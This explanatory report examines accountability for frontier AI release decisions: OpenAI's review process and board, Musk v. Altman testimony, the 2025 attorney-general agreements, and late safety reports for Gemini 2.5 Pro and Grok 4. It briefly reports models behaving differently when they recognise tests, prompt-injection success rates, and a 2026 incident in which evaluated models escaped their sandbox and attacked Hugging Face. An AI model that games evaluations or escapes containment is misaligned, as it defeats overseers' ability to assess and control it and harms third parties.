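# Whether AI labs can be held to account for releasing capabilities without safeguards

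## What a release decision is and what it takes to hold one to account

A release decision is a developer's choice to make an AI model or feature available outside the company, including the terms of release. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, mostly make these decisions alone. They include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science with advisers from more than 30 countries, found no established mechanism for checking, before a model is released, whether its developer is right to judge the risks acceptable.

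Some developers have released capabilities before the safeguards for them were ready, or before publishing any account of their safety tests. A safeguard, or guardrail, is a measure that limits what a released system will do or who can use it, such as a content filter or an age check. Whether anyone can hold a developer to account for releasing a capability without one depends partly on law and partly on how companies decide what to release.

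### The stages of a release

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, describes the company's process in some detail, and other large developers follow a broadly similar order.

Staff first test the new model's capabilities with automated evaluations that stand in for the real danger, since they cannot have it attack an actual power grid. OpenAI decides in advance which scores suggest that a model may have reached a capability threshold, the level of a dangerous ability at which company policy calls for more safeguards. A low score can help rule out a danger, but a high score does not prove that the model could do the real task, so the company also uses experts who try to provoke harmful behaviour (red-teaming) and sometimes outside evaluators. It treats any single result as a lower bound on what users may later get out of the model. That caution is justified, because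 Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to recognise a test and behave differently in it.

Engineers then choose the safeguards. They can train the model to refuse certain requests, screen what users type and what the model returns, watch accounts for misuse, and restrict access. Each of these has weaknesses, so developers combine several, which an update to the *International AI Safety Report* calls defence in depth (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025).

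The next step is sign-off. At OpenAI, an internal panel of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group reads separate reports on the model's capabilities and its safeguards, then estimates the residual risk, meaning the danger that remains with the safeguards on. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the panel makes a recommendation, the company's leadership approves or rejects it, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. If the residual risk is too high, the model stays in-house until staff add protections that lower it. If the risk is acceptable, the company writes down why, along with the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning would no longer hold. This document is the closest thing to a record of the release decision.

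Developers usually publish a system card (some call it a model card) at launch, which reports on the model's tests, risks and safeguards. They may release the model to a few selected customers first and to the public later. After launch, the developer monitors use and investigates incidents. If things go badly, it can withdraw the model, but only while the model runs on computers it controls. A company that publishes open weights, which are model files that anyone can download, run and modify, cannot recall them. It also cannot count on safeguards inside the files to last. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which fewer than 100 training examples were enough to restore knowledge that developers had tried to make a model unlearn.

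OpenAI designed its framework to address severe harm, such as a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. It focuses on four dangers: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, large-scale manipulation and loss of human control over a model. It mostly doesn't cover harm to individuals, such as a chatbot's effect on one distressed user or a fake sexual image of one schoolgirl. A developer could follow every step above and still release something that causes harms like these.

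### Why a capability and its safeguards can ship at different times

One example is OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), staff determined on 7 August that the model might have reached Critical, the highest cybersecurity threshold in the company's framework. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), dated 1 September, confirmed that it had. With suitable tools, Astra could find previously unknown security holes and work out attacks on well-defended systems without a human directing the individual steps.

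That ability came out of training, but the protections were developed separately and on their own timetable. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI trained the model to refuse harmful cyber requests more reliably, added defences against misuse, and set up monitoring that can stop suspicious activity. It also kept the strongest cyber abilities for a small group of trusted testers. Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) that everyone else would get the model in stages, starting with a limited set of organisations, followed by paying ChatGPT users and software developers in the following days. OpenAI published its *Safety overview* (2026) on launch day.

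Astra would have been just as capable if OpenAI had launched it with weaker safeguards. Capabilities and safeguards aren't entirely separate, because refusal training changes the model itself, while filters and access rules don't. But a company can generally finish the capability before the safeguards, and commercial pressure is mainly to deliver the capability. Safeguards can also get in customers' way. OpenAI acknowledged that its limits on Astra would block some legitimate work to fix security flaws.

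### Four situations that look alike from outside

The charge that a company "released without safeguards" can mean several things, and they call for different evidence.

Sometimes a developer launches a feature with no safeguard against a particular misuse. For example, a company might open a chatbot to teenagers with no age check and no special handling of talk about suicide. The argument is then about whether the developer should have foreseen the problem.

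More often, a safeguard exists but is weak. Bengio and colleagues reported in 2025 that skilled attackers, given ten attempts, got past models' defences against prompt injection (inputs written to make a model ignore its instructions) about half the time. One crowd-sourced exercise produced over 60,000 successful attacks. A single successful attack is therefore poor evidence of carelessness, since every developer's model would fail some of the time. It matters more whether the developer knew how weak the defence was and whether a better one was available at reasonable cost.

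A safeguard may also be untested or undocumented. It might work, but nobody outside the company can tell, and perhaps nobody inside can either. This lack of evidence is the usual complaint when a company releases a model without a system card. Publishing documentation is not enough to fix this. Bengio and colleagues cite an OECD review of 20 organisations, few of which disclosed their full methods or systematically checked whether the controls they described worked in practice.

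Finally, developers remove safeguards on purpose when they run a model inside the company for testing, training or research. Testers need a version that complies, because a model that refuses to write an attack reveals little about whether it could write one. Containment and monitoring then have to replace refusals. OpenAI said in August 2026 that its monitoring had not covered all internal runs in which models used tools. It also said, as Axios reported, that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented a security incident during internal testing that summer. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, sets out separate protections for research, internal deployment and external deployment. Because these internal runs are not releases, rules that apply only at launch do not cover them.

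### Safety frameworks as if-then commitments

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and which safeguards each level requires. It consists mainly of if-then commitments. For example, a developer might commit to tightening security, restricting deployment and monitoring use in real time if tests show that a model could meaningfully help a novice make a biological weapon. Under Meta's framework, as Bengio and colleagues summarise it, the company releases a moderate-risk model with suitable mitigations, does not release a high-risk model, and stops developing a critical-risk model.

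The arrangement is appealing because the company commits itself before it knows the result and before it has a finished product to sell. But it can be hard to tell whether the "if" condition has been met. In 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each released models after tests that could not rule out help with biological weapons, and each applied the stronger safeguards as a precaution. OpenAI judged that Astra met the condition, which triggered safeguards during development as well as before release.

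METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, proposed the idea in 2023. Sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish such policies, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies with published frameworks as of December 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists Mistral AI, Minimax and Zhipu AI among the companies that had signed but not yet published. The gap remains largest among Chinese developers. The Future of Life Institute, a campaigning non-profit, had seven experts grade nine companies for its *AI Safety Index* (2026), which recorded no published framework at Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek or Z.ai as of that summer.

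The commitments in the twelve frameworks vary. METR found capability thresholds in nine of them, conditions for halting a deployment in nine, and conditions for halting development in eight. All twelve addressed accountability, but METR required only an intention to set up oversight, which is an easy test to pass.

The developer also sets the threshold, runs the test, interprets the result and can amend the framework. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's framework since September 2023, five of them from February 2026 onwards. Some revision is healthy in a young field, but the Future of Life Institute's reviewers concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if a model approached a red line. Outsiders have little basis for holding a company to a commitment it can loosen once it becomes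 a constraint, unless a law requires the company to follow what it published, as California's SB 53 now does for the largest developers.

### Four questions about any release

To hold a developer to account is to get answers to four questions.

Holding a release decision to account usually requires knowing who within the company made it, because a panel may have advised against a launch that an executive then approved. The Future of Life Institute could not establish which internal body at Google DeepMind, if any, can halt a deployment independently of the executives.

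Holding a release decision to account involves identifying the standard it had to meet, which might be the developer's own framework, a statute, or the general duty to take reasonable care. Where no standard applied, critics can call a release reckless, but they cannot show that it broke a rule.

Journalists and researchers can ask a company to explain a release decision, while a board, a regulator or a court can require it to. A court can also order the company to hand over internal emails and test results.

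The consequences a company faces for a release can range from none, to bad publicity and a hurried fix, to damages, fines and an order to withdraw the product. A company that explains itself fully but faces no consequences is transparent but only partly accountable.

### The legal routes

Five kinds of legal claim recur in disputes over AI releases, and each has a different standard and different rules on who may sue.

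To hold a developer legally at fault for negligence, an injured person has to show that the developer owed them reasonable care, failed to take it, and thereby caused the injury. Internal warnings before a launch are valuable evidence because they can help show what the developer knew.

Strict product liability makes a manufacturer responsible for harm from a defective product, without proof of carelessness. The claimant points to a design flaw or a missing warning. In AI cases, the parties often first dispute whether a chatbot is a product.

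Consumer deception occurs when a company misdescribes what it sells, for instance by advertising a product as safe despite having reason to doubt its safety. California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL) forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and public prosecutors can enforce it without proving that anyone suffered a physical injury.

Public nuisance is conduct that unreasonably interferes with a right shared by the public, such as health or safety. A government can ask a court to stop it. American states and cities have sued makers of opioids and lead paint for public nuisance, with mixed results.

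A regulatory penalty depends on a specific duty in legislation, such as a duty to publish a safety report. An agency or attorney general can seek a fine for a breach even if no one was harmed. SB 53 and the European Union's AI Act both work this way.

### Where people disagree

Some people argue that it is enough to hold AI developers liable after harm occurs. Developers know their models better than any official does, so making them pay for damage gives the best-informed party a reason to be careful, and useful products don't have to wait for a permit. But it can be very hard to prove that a model's answer caused a particular injury, lawsuits take years, and no company could compensate the victims of an engineered pandemic.

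Those who want approval before release start from that last point. Regulators already review medicines and aircraft designs before the public is exposed to them, and the case is stronger for open weights because a mistaken release can't be undone. Opponents doubt that the tests are good enough to base a licence on. Bengio and colleagues write that governments may lock in measures that don't work if they act early, but may act too late if they wait for conclusive evidence.

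A middle view is that developers should disclose what they do and otherwise govern themselves. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on roughly these grounds, praising it for requiring openness while leaving companies flexibility in how they build their safeguards. Analysts at the California State Assembly called the bill "very light-touch" compared with its predecessor, which the governor vetoed in 2024. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, OpenAI proposed in June 2026 that the California, New York and Illinois laws be written into federal law. The approach assumes that publicity will shame companies into good conduct and help legislators learn what to require later. It works only if somebody checks the disclosures, and Bengio and colleagues found that external checks on whether developers keep to their frameworks remain limited.

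Others place responsibility mainly on the users who cause harm. A person who breaks into a hospital's network with an AI model has committed a crime, the developer's terms of use forbade it, and we do not usually sue the maker of a general-purpose tool for what a criminal did with it. This argument is persuasive for deliberate misuse by someone the police can find. It is much weaker when the user is the one who gets hurt, or when a model does damage that no user asked for. American legislators have so far taken a different approach. The California and New York laws place their duties on model developers alone, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of frontier AI rules.

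## OpenAI's safety reviews and its board, 2022 to 2026

The people best placed to stop a bad release work for the company making it, because they see the test results first and can act before outsiders know the model exists. OpenAI is the best-documented example. A nonprofit board with the power to dismiss the chief executive has overseen the business since before ChatGPT, and many of the people involved have since testified under oath in a lawsuit.

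### The joint board with Microsoft

Microsoft invested heavily in OpenAI and built OpenAI's models into its own products, so the two companies created a joint panel, the Deployment Safety Board, to review models before release. In a paper for the UK government's 2023 AI safety summit, Microsoft dated the panel's procedures to 2021. The companies agreed on capability thresholds, and any model that reached one had to be reviewed before it was first released or added to a product. Staff documented how they had identified, measured and reduced the risks, and included results from adversarial testing and outside evaluators where appropriate. Microsoft then ran its own review of the finished product, because some safeguards only exist at that stage.

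The review process was fairly serious for 2021, when no law required anything like it. The panel reviewed several frontier models, including GPT-4. But the panel belonged to the two companies that wanted to release the models. Microsoft's description of the process covers what triggered a review and what paperwork it required, but includes no penalty for a team that went ahead without a review.

### Three reported lapses

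The fullest public account of what went wrong is a 2025 excerpt from *Wall Street Journal* reporter Keach Hagey's book about OpenAI. It describes three times when someone skipped the joint panel's review or misdescribed it.

In one case, according to Windows Central's summary of the *Journal*'s reporting, Microsoft rolled out a test of the unreleased GPT-4 in India without the panel's approval. An independent director of OpenAI learned of it from an employee, after a board meeting that Sam Altman, the chief executive, had attended. In *OpenAI #12*, a commentary on the same reporting, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz puts more of the blame on Altman for allowing the test and not telling the directors about the breach.

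Microsoft's public statement on its Indian tests predates these reports. In February 2023, after its Bing chatbot (code-named Sydney) had alarmed users, a spokesperson told Semafor that the company had begun testing a chat feature in India in late 2020, "based on earlier models". Both this and the *Journal*'s account could be true, since a chatbot that started on older models might have received GPT-4 later. The statement doesn't address whether anyone obtained the panel's approval.

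In the winter of 2022, Altman told OpenAI's directors that the joint panel had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a newsletter's summary of Hagey's excerpt. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later found that it had approved only one. This is arguably the most serious of the three allegations for the board's power over releases, because Altman allegedly gave the directors false assurance about the check they relied on.

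The last involves GPT-4 Turbo, a faster and cheaper version of GPT-4 that OpenAI announced in November 2023. Altman allegedly told Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, that the legal department had said the model did not need to go through the panel. The company's top lawyer denied saying so. Mowshowitz thinks Altman deserved to lose the job, but calls skipping this review "not crazy". A variant of a model the panel has already examined may not need a second full examination. The complaint is that Altman misrepresented who had authorised the exemption.

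### The dismissal of November 2023

Toner said in a podcast interview that OpenAI had launched ChatGPT in November 2022 without telling the board beforehand (Fortune, 2024). She also said that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's formal safety processes.

The board dismissed Altman a year after that launch, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it but giving almost no detail. In a statement to employees that weekend, quoted by Fortune (2023), the company denied that the reason was malfeasance or "anything related to our financial, business, safety, or security/privacy practices" and blamed a breakdown in communication. Hundreds of employees signed a letter asking the directors to resign. Altman returned within five days, and Toner and Tasha McCauley, who had both voted to remove him, left the board.

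Mowshowitz thinks the directors fired Altman because he had deceived colleagues, including by telling one director that another wanted Toner off the board. He rejects the common account of a safety-minded board trying to stop a reckless company, which he thinks Altman's allies spread. The evidence mostly supports his reading. No director has said that the board fired Altman because a particular model was too dangerous to release. But the company's statement that safety practices had nothing to do with the firing looks too strong, because some of the alleged deception concerned safety reviews. A board can't judge a release if it can't trust what it is told about those reviews, even if every model so far has turned out fine.

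The episode also suggests that dismissing a chief executive is an impractical way to enforce safety reviews. The directors had the legal authority to remove him and used it, but the staff forced them to reverse the decision. Even for a board that handled the politics better, dismissal would be a poor response to one skipped review because it might destroy the company. To control releases, directors need the power to hold back a single model, and they need to hear about the model in time to use that power.

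### What Musk v. Altman added

In 2024, Elon Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, accusing them of abandoning a charitable mission to enrich themselves. Musk had co-founded OpenAI and given it $38 million in its early years. OpenAI replied that it had never promised to remain a nonprofit forever and that Musk, who now owned a competitor, was trying to undermine it. At the three-week trial in Oakland, California, in April and May 2026, witnesses repeated several of the allegations about safety reviews under oath.

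Murati's testimony mattered most. Futurism's *Under Oath* reported on her video deposition, in which she said Altman had wrongly told her that OpenAI's legal team had cleared a new model to bypass the safety panel. Her account calls for some caution because she had left to start a competing company. But it is harder to dismiss as a grudge, since she had wanted Altman to stay in 2023 and supported his return. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026) quotes her as fearing that OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart" without him.

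Toner testified that she learned about ChatGPT from screenshots on Twitter, according to Lopatto, who covered the trial for The Verge. This didn't surprise Toner, who was used to the board being poorly informed. Shivon Zilis, another former director, said that the board "voiced extreme concern" that the launch had happened without any communication. Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children, so her account is weaker evidence on its own, but it matches Toner's. McCauley testified that directors had "real doubts" about whether they could trust what the chief executive told them.

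Musk's lawyers also called David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, as an expert on nonprofit governance. They asked him to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely told others that it needed none. Piedmont Exedra reported that Schizer said a board could not accept that conduct even if the model later proved safe. His opinion is sensible, but it rests on the assumption, and he did not investigate the facts. Musk's side was paying him $1,500 an hour.

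Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI safety employee, testified that the company grew more commercial and dissolved the teams working on long-term risk. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* reported that, under cross-examination by OpenAI's lawyers, she agreed that in her "speculative opinion" OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of xAI, Musk's company. Her answer hurts Musk's credibility as a champion of safety, but it has no bearing on whether OpenAI followed its procedures.

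The court never decided the merits of Musk's claims against OpenAI. AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported that the nine advisory jurors deliberated for two hours and found that Musk had sued too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted their finding and dismissed the claims. Musk promised to appeal. Gerrit De Vynck, a *Washington Post* reporter who watched the trial, told Bennett and Holmes of PBS that nobody can be sure how the jury would have ruled on the other questions.

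Even a victory for Musk would have settled little about safety. His claims concerned a charity and its money, and the judge told the lawyers at the start that "this is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. Testimony about model reviews served as evidence about Altman's honesty and the board's weakness. The trial made OpenAI's leaders explain their safety decisions publicly and under oath, but no court was responsible for judging those decisions.

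### Who can halt a release now

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can only advise the company's leadership. The Safety and Security Committee, which OpenAI's board formed in May 2024, has a veto. Peters reported in The Verge that OpenAI made it an independent oversight committee that September, with the power to delay a launch until the company had dealt with safety concerns. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist, chairs the committee, and its other members in September 2024 were Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman.

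At first this was only the company's own arrangement, which the board could have undone. It became more binding when OpenAI sought to restructure. The company had proposed to end the nonprofit's oversight of the business. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters, supervise charities, and they objected. Under the deal that followed in October 2025, the nonprofit kept control of a new public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter commits it to a stated public purpose as well as to its shareholders.

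The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed, contains the terms that matter most for releases. Clause 11 lets the committee order OpenAI to reduce a risk and, if necessary, stop a model's release altogether, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it.

Under Clause 8, the for-profit company's directors may consider only the mission on safety and security issues, not "the pecuniary interests of stockholders" or any other interest. Clause 9 keeps the committee under the nonprofit and requires a contract giving it "an effective approval right" over the company's safety-related actions. Clause 12 commits OpenAI to continue reducing risks "to teens and others". The promise is vague, but it covers the ordinary consumer harms that safety frameworks mostly leave out.

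Delaware obtained similar commitments. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) adds that the attorney general will receive advance notice of significant corporate governance changes. Kolter, as chair, is not allowed to sit on the for-profit board, but he can observe all its meetings and see the information its directors get. This access is an obvious remedy for the ignorance Toner described.

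These terms are much harder to drop than a company policy. Under the California agreement, disputes go to the San Francisco Superior Court, and neither side can end the agreement without the other's written consent. But it contains no schedule of fines, and it applies only to the attorney general and OpenAI. Anyone else who thinks OpenAI has broken it has to persuade the attorney general to act. According to Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026), a coalition of labour, philanthropic and civic groups tried this during the Musk trial by asking California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to revisit the deal in light of the testimony.

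### Whether the committee has used its power

Kolter testified on 12 May 2026 that the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models". On many other occasions, Kolter said, it had asked for more information before its final review, and waiting for answers had delayed the model. Kolter also said there had been no pushback. Not For Private Gain (2026), an audit of OpenAI's compliance with the 2025 agreements, cites the trial transcript for this testimony, and Lopatto and Field reported the two formal requests from the courtroom.

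Kolter's testimony is evidence that a body inside a developer can slow a release, but there is almost no other evidence. OpenAI has not said which models the committee delayed, for how long, or what it wanted fixed, and there is no public case of the committee refusing a release. The testimony is consistent with two one-day delays to finish paperwork or two month-long delays over a serious danger. The company's lack of pushback could mean that it respects the committee or that the committee asked for little.

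Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen, who doubted the nonprofit's control from the start, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that it was "illusory" because nothing showed that the nonprofit had ever made the business follow its values. Kolter's testimony weakens that claim somewhat. Who the overseers are and what help they have are stronger grounds for doubt.

Not For Private Gain counted ten directors of the nonprofit in September 2026, nine of whom also sat on the for-profit board. It counted six with commercial ties to OpenAI or its market, such as running a company that is a large OpenAI customer. The agreements required a second director, besides Kolter, to serve only on the nonprofit board by late October 2026, and OpenAI had not yet named one. The committee's members are part-time, and the groups found no public sign that it has dedicated staff. Kolter testified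 that about 200 people work on safety at OpenAI, but they belong to the business that the committee is supposed to check, so the committee depends on the company to tell it which risks need attention.

In the summer of 2026, during cybersecurity evaluations, OpenAI's models escaped the isolated environment meant to contain them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's responders had linked suspicious activity to the evaluation on 27 June but advised that stopping it "was not required". After the models crashed an internal server on 4 July, the company patched it and resumed the tests three days later, before the attack on Hugging Face. Although the incident did not involve a release, it fell within the committee's remit because the agreements cover model development as well as deployment.

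It is unknown whether anyone told the committee about the earlier warnings. OpenAI has said that the committee will oversee the investigation. The audit treats the incident as a sign that OpenAI may have breached its duty to consider only the mission in safety decisions. That inference seems weak, because engineers can misjudge a danger without thinking about shareholders. The audit's complaint about missing information is more convincing. The contract that gives the committee its approval right is not public, so outsiders cannot tell which decisions count as "safety and security" and need approval. As of September 2026, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, last updated in April 2025, also did not mention the committee's power to stop a deployment.

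### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI employees, is a public benefit corporation with no nonprofit parent. A separate Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, owns a special class of shares. These shares let the trust elect some of the directors at first and a majority over time.

The trust mostly works through appointments. It can choose directors who care about safety and replace them if they don't, but it has no express right to halt a particular model like the one in clause 11. Under Anthropic's safety framework as of 2024, the chief executive and a designated safety officer decided on deployment and shared their reasoning with the board and the trust. The trustees are more independent of the business than OpenAI's overlapping directors, but further from the release decision. When Anthropic described the arrangement in 2023,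 it said that a sufficiently large supermajority of stockholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent. No attorney general has a signed agreement that would prevent such a change.

### What directors owe, and to whom

Directors of a Delaware company owe it duties of care and loyalty, and courts treat a duty of oversight as part of loyalty. The standard for oversight comes from the 1996 *Caremark* case. Directors breach the duty of oversight if they make no good-faith effort to set up a system for learning about serious risks, or if they have one and consciously ignore its warnings. Poor judgement alone is not a breach, and most suits alleging one fail.

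Claims that directors failed in their duty of oversight can succeed where safety is central to the business. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let a shareholder's suit proceed against directors of Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker, after a listeria outbreak killed three people. The board had no committee or regular process for monitoring food safety. By analogy, an AI developer's directors would be open to a similar claim if they never asked about model safety. OpenAI's board has a safety committee, so a claimant would probably have to prove that directors saw a clear warning and still allowed the release. Directors whom a chief executive had misled would have a good defence. The claimant might then have a case against the executive, since a Delaware court held in 2023 that officers also owe a duty of oversight.

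Directors of a public benefit corporation must also balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in its charter. This gives them wide discretion, because almost any decision strikes some balance. OpenAI's mission-only rule for safety issues is stricter. In practice, it protects a director who votes to delay a lucrative model from investors who complain about the lost revenue.

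A public benefit corporation's balancing duty is weak because only shareholders can enforce it, and they generally need to own at least 2 per cent of the shares. At OpenAI, that means the nonprofit and some very large investors, who tend to profit from fast releases. Delaware law gives members of the public no such claim, even when the company's charter names them as the people it should benefit. If shareholders win an oversight suit on the company's behalf, the damages normally go to the company.

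The attorney general represents the nonprofit's beneficiaries, whom the Delaware Department of Justice describes in OpenAI's case as "all of humanity". In practice, any claim on their behalf against OpenAI's directors depends mainly on two elected attorneys general who have many other responsibilities. A person injured by a chatbot would instead have to sue the company over the product.

### Employees as a check

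Much of what the board learned about the lapses came from staff. An employee told a director about the India test. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a director, collected dozens of examples of alleged dishonesty by Altman, many backed by screenshots from Murati's messages. Insiders also alleged in 2024 that OpenAI had squeezed GPT-4o's safety testing into about a week. A company representative, quoted in an article carried by the Sun Journal, said the team responsible had top executives' full support.

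For years, OpenAI's exit agreements barred former employees from criticising the company or revealing that the restriction existed. Those who refused to sign or broke the terms risked losing their equity, a strong reason to stay quiet for anyone whose shares made up most of their savings. After the terms became public in May 2024, Altman apologised and said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and the company released most former employees from the restriction.

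That dealt with contracts, but whistleblower statutes still mainly protected people who reported illegal conduct, and releasing a poorly tested model was usually legal. Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind made this point in an open letter in June 2024 and asked companies to let staff raise risk-related concerns with the board, regulators and independent experts without retaliation.

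California's SB 53 now fills part of the gap by protecting employees who assess or manage the most severe risks when they report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the statute. An engineer on another team who thinks a new image feature will be used to make fake nude images of schoolgirls would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law, and would need reasonable cause to believe that launching the feature was illegal.

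## Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, released before a safety report

Before 2026, the United States had almost no laws specifically governing AI model releases, so outside critics mostly had to judge releases against companies' public promises. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4 are good tests of whether such promises bind a developer, because both models reached the public in 2025 before any safety report did.

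### What the companies promised

Seven companies made the first set of promises at the White House on 21 July 2023. Ee and O'Brien's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* lists them as Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Inflection. The sixth of their eight commitments, in the White House's *Ensuring, Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), was to "publish reports for all new significant model public releases within scope". Each report should cover the model's safety evaluations, significant limitations, effects on society and adversarial testing results. Companies could leave out details of dangerous capabilities if disclosing those details would be irresponsible.

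The commitment covered only models "within scope", meaning those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", so a company could release a model slightly weaker than the best one on the market without having to produce a report. The commitment also had no deadline or penalty, and nobody to check compliance.

The Seoul commitments of 21 May 2024 went further. Google signed them, and so did xAI, which had not joined the White House pledge. According to AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archived copy of the text, the companies agreed to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in France. They also agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk and, "in the extreme", not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. They promised to report their models' capabilities and limitations publicly, and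 to explain "how, if at all", governments and other outsiders took part in assessing the risks.

The Seoul text also lets a company withhold information if releasing it would increase risk, or if it is too commercially sensitive to justify disclosure, though the company should still share the details with its home government or another trusted body. More importantly, a company's approach to any of the commitments "may evolve in the future" as long as it publicly explains why.

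*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* scored 16 companies on the 2023 promises, using only what they disclosed. The average was 52 per cent, and OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent. Companies did worst on protecting their model weights from theft, with 11 of the 16 scoring zero. Some may have had good security they chose not to describe, so the study is better evidence of poor disclosure than of poor practice.

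### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a model card and advertised it as its most capable model yet. On 2 April, a spokesperson said that Google had tested the model before release and that a card was "forthcoming" (Nolan and Kahn, 2025, *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*).

TechCrunch's *Google is shipping Gemini models faster than its AI safety reports* (2025) gives Google's explanation that the release was "experimental" and that the model card would come when the model was more generally available. A limited trial is a sensible way to find problems, but this one wasn't very limited. People could use the model through two of Google's public services, and Google was also offering it widely to American college students, so the label would not have kept it from someone looking for help with a weapon.

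In mid-April, three weeks after the launch, Google published a six-page model card. The company told Kahn and Nolan (2025), in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, that any suggestion that it had broken its commitments was "inaccurate", and that it would publish a fuller report once per model family. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called the card "meager". He suspected that Google had not finished its safety tests before the launch, but the card had too little detail for him to rule out that Google had finished them and decided to hold back the results until the full release. A longer report followed in late June.

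On 29 August, 60 members of the UK Parliament accused Google DeepMind of "a troubling breach of trust". The campaign group PauseAI organised the letter and now lists 63 signatories on its page for the *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025). As Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, reported, they asked the company to do three things:

- define deployment as the moment when the public can use a model
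- publish safety reports on a set timetable
- name the outside testers for each release and the dates of their tests

Google replied that it was honouring its commitments. It also told Nolan that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, was one of the testers of its models, including Gemini 2.5. Google had not answered a question about this in April.

The lawmakers were right about the spirit of the promises, because a safety report helps outsiders judge a release only if they have it when the model comes out. Google had a better case on the wording than its critics acknowledged, since neither set of promises required a report by launch day and Google did eventually publish one. The definition of deployment that the letter asked for would have closed this gap in the promises.

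Other companies used the same leeway. OpenAI published the system card for Deep Research, its research tool, weeks after first releasing it. It published no safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model". That argument is consistent with the White House scope clause, but Kahn and Nolan pointed out that OpenAI was advertising GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, an older model whose safety report had identified certain risks. Nobody outside the company could tell whether GPT-4.1 had made those risks worse.

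### Grok 4

xAI launched Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 without a system card. The timing was awkward, because an earlier version of Grok had just praised Hitler on X, Musk's social network. xAI apologised for those posts a few days after the launch. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, quotes Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, who called the missing report "reckless". Boaz Barak of OpenAI made a similar complaint, which Futurism's *Ring The Alarm* covered, and added that even the Chinese developer DeepSeek published such reports.

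Both men work for xAI's competitors, and OpenAI had also published reports late. But anyone could check whether xAI had published a card. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, replied that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities. He gave no results, and xAI did not answer Fortune's questions about whether a card existed.

Users found that Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before giving its own on political subjects. xAI said it had investigated at once and adjusted the model's instructions. A system card would have let outsiders see what xAI had tested for, though it might not have predicted this behaviour.

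xAI was already behind on its Seoul promise. In February 2025 it had published only a draft framework, and it then missed its own deadline for the final version, as Wiggers (2025), in *xAI’s promised safety report is MIA*, reported. The final framework is dated 20 August 2025. A model card for Grok 4 came out with it, six weeks after the launch.

### Fewer than 1 answer in 20

The August framework contains a rule that seems unusually precise. xAI (2025) would deploy a system only if it had "an answer rate of less than 1 out of 20 on restricted queries". Restricted queries are requests the model should refuse, such as those for help with a biological weapon. To apply the rule, xAI gives the model a set of these requests and checks that it answers less than 5 per cent of them.

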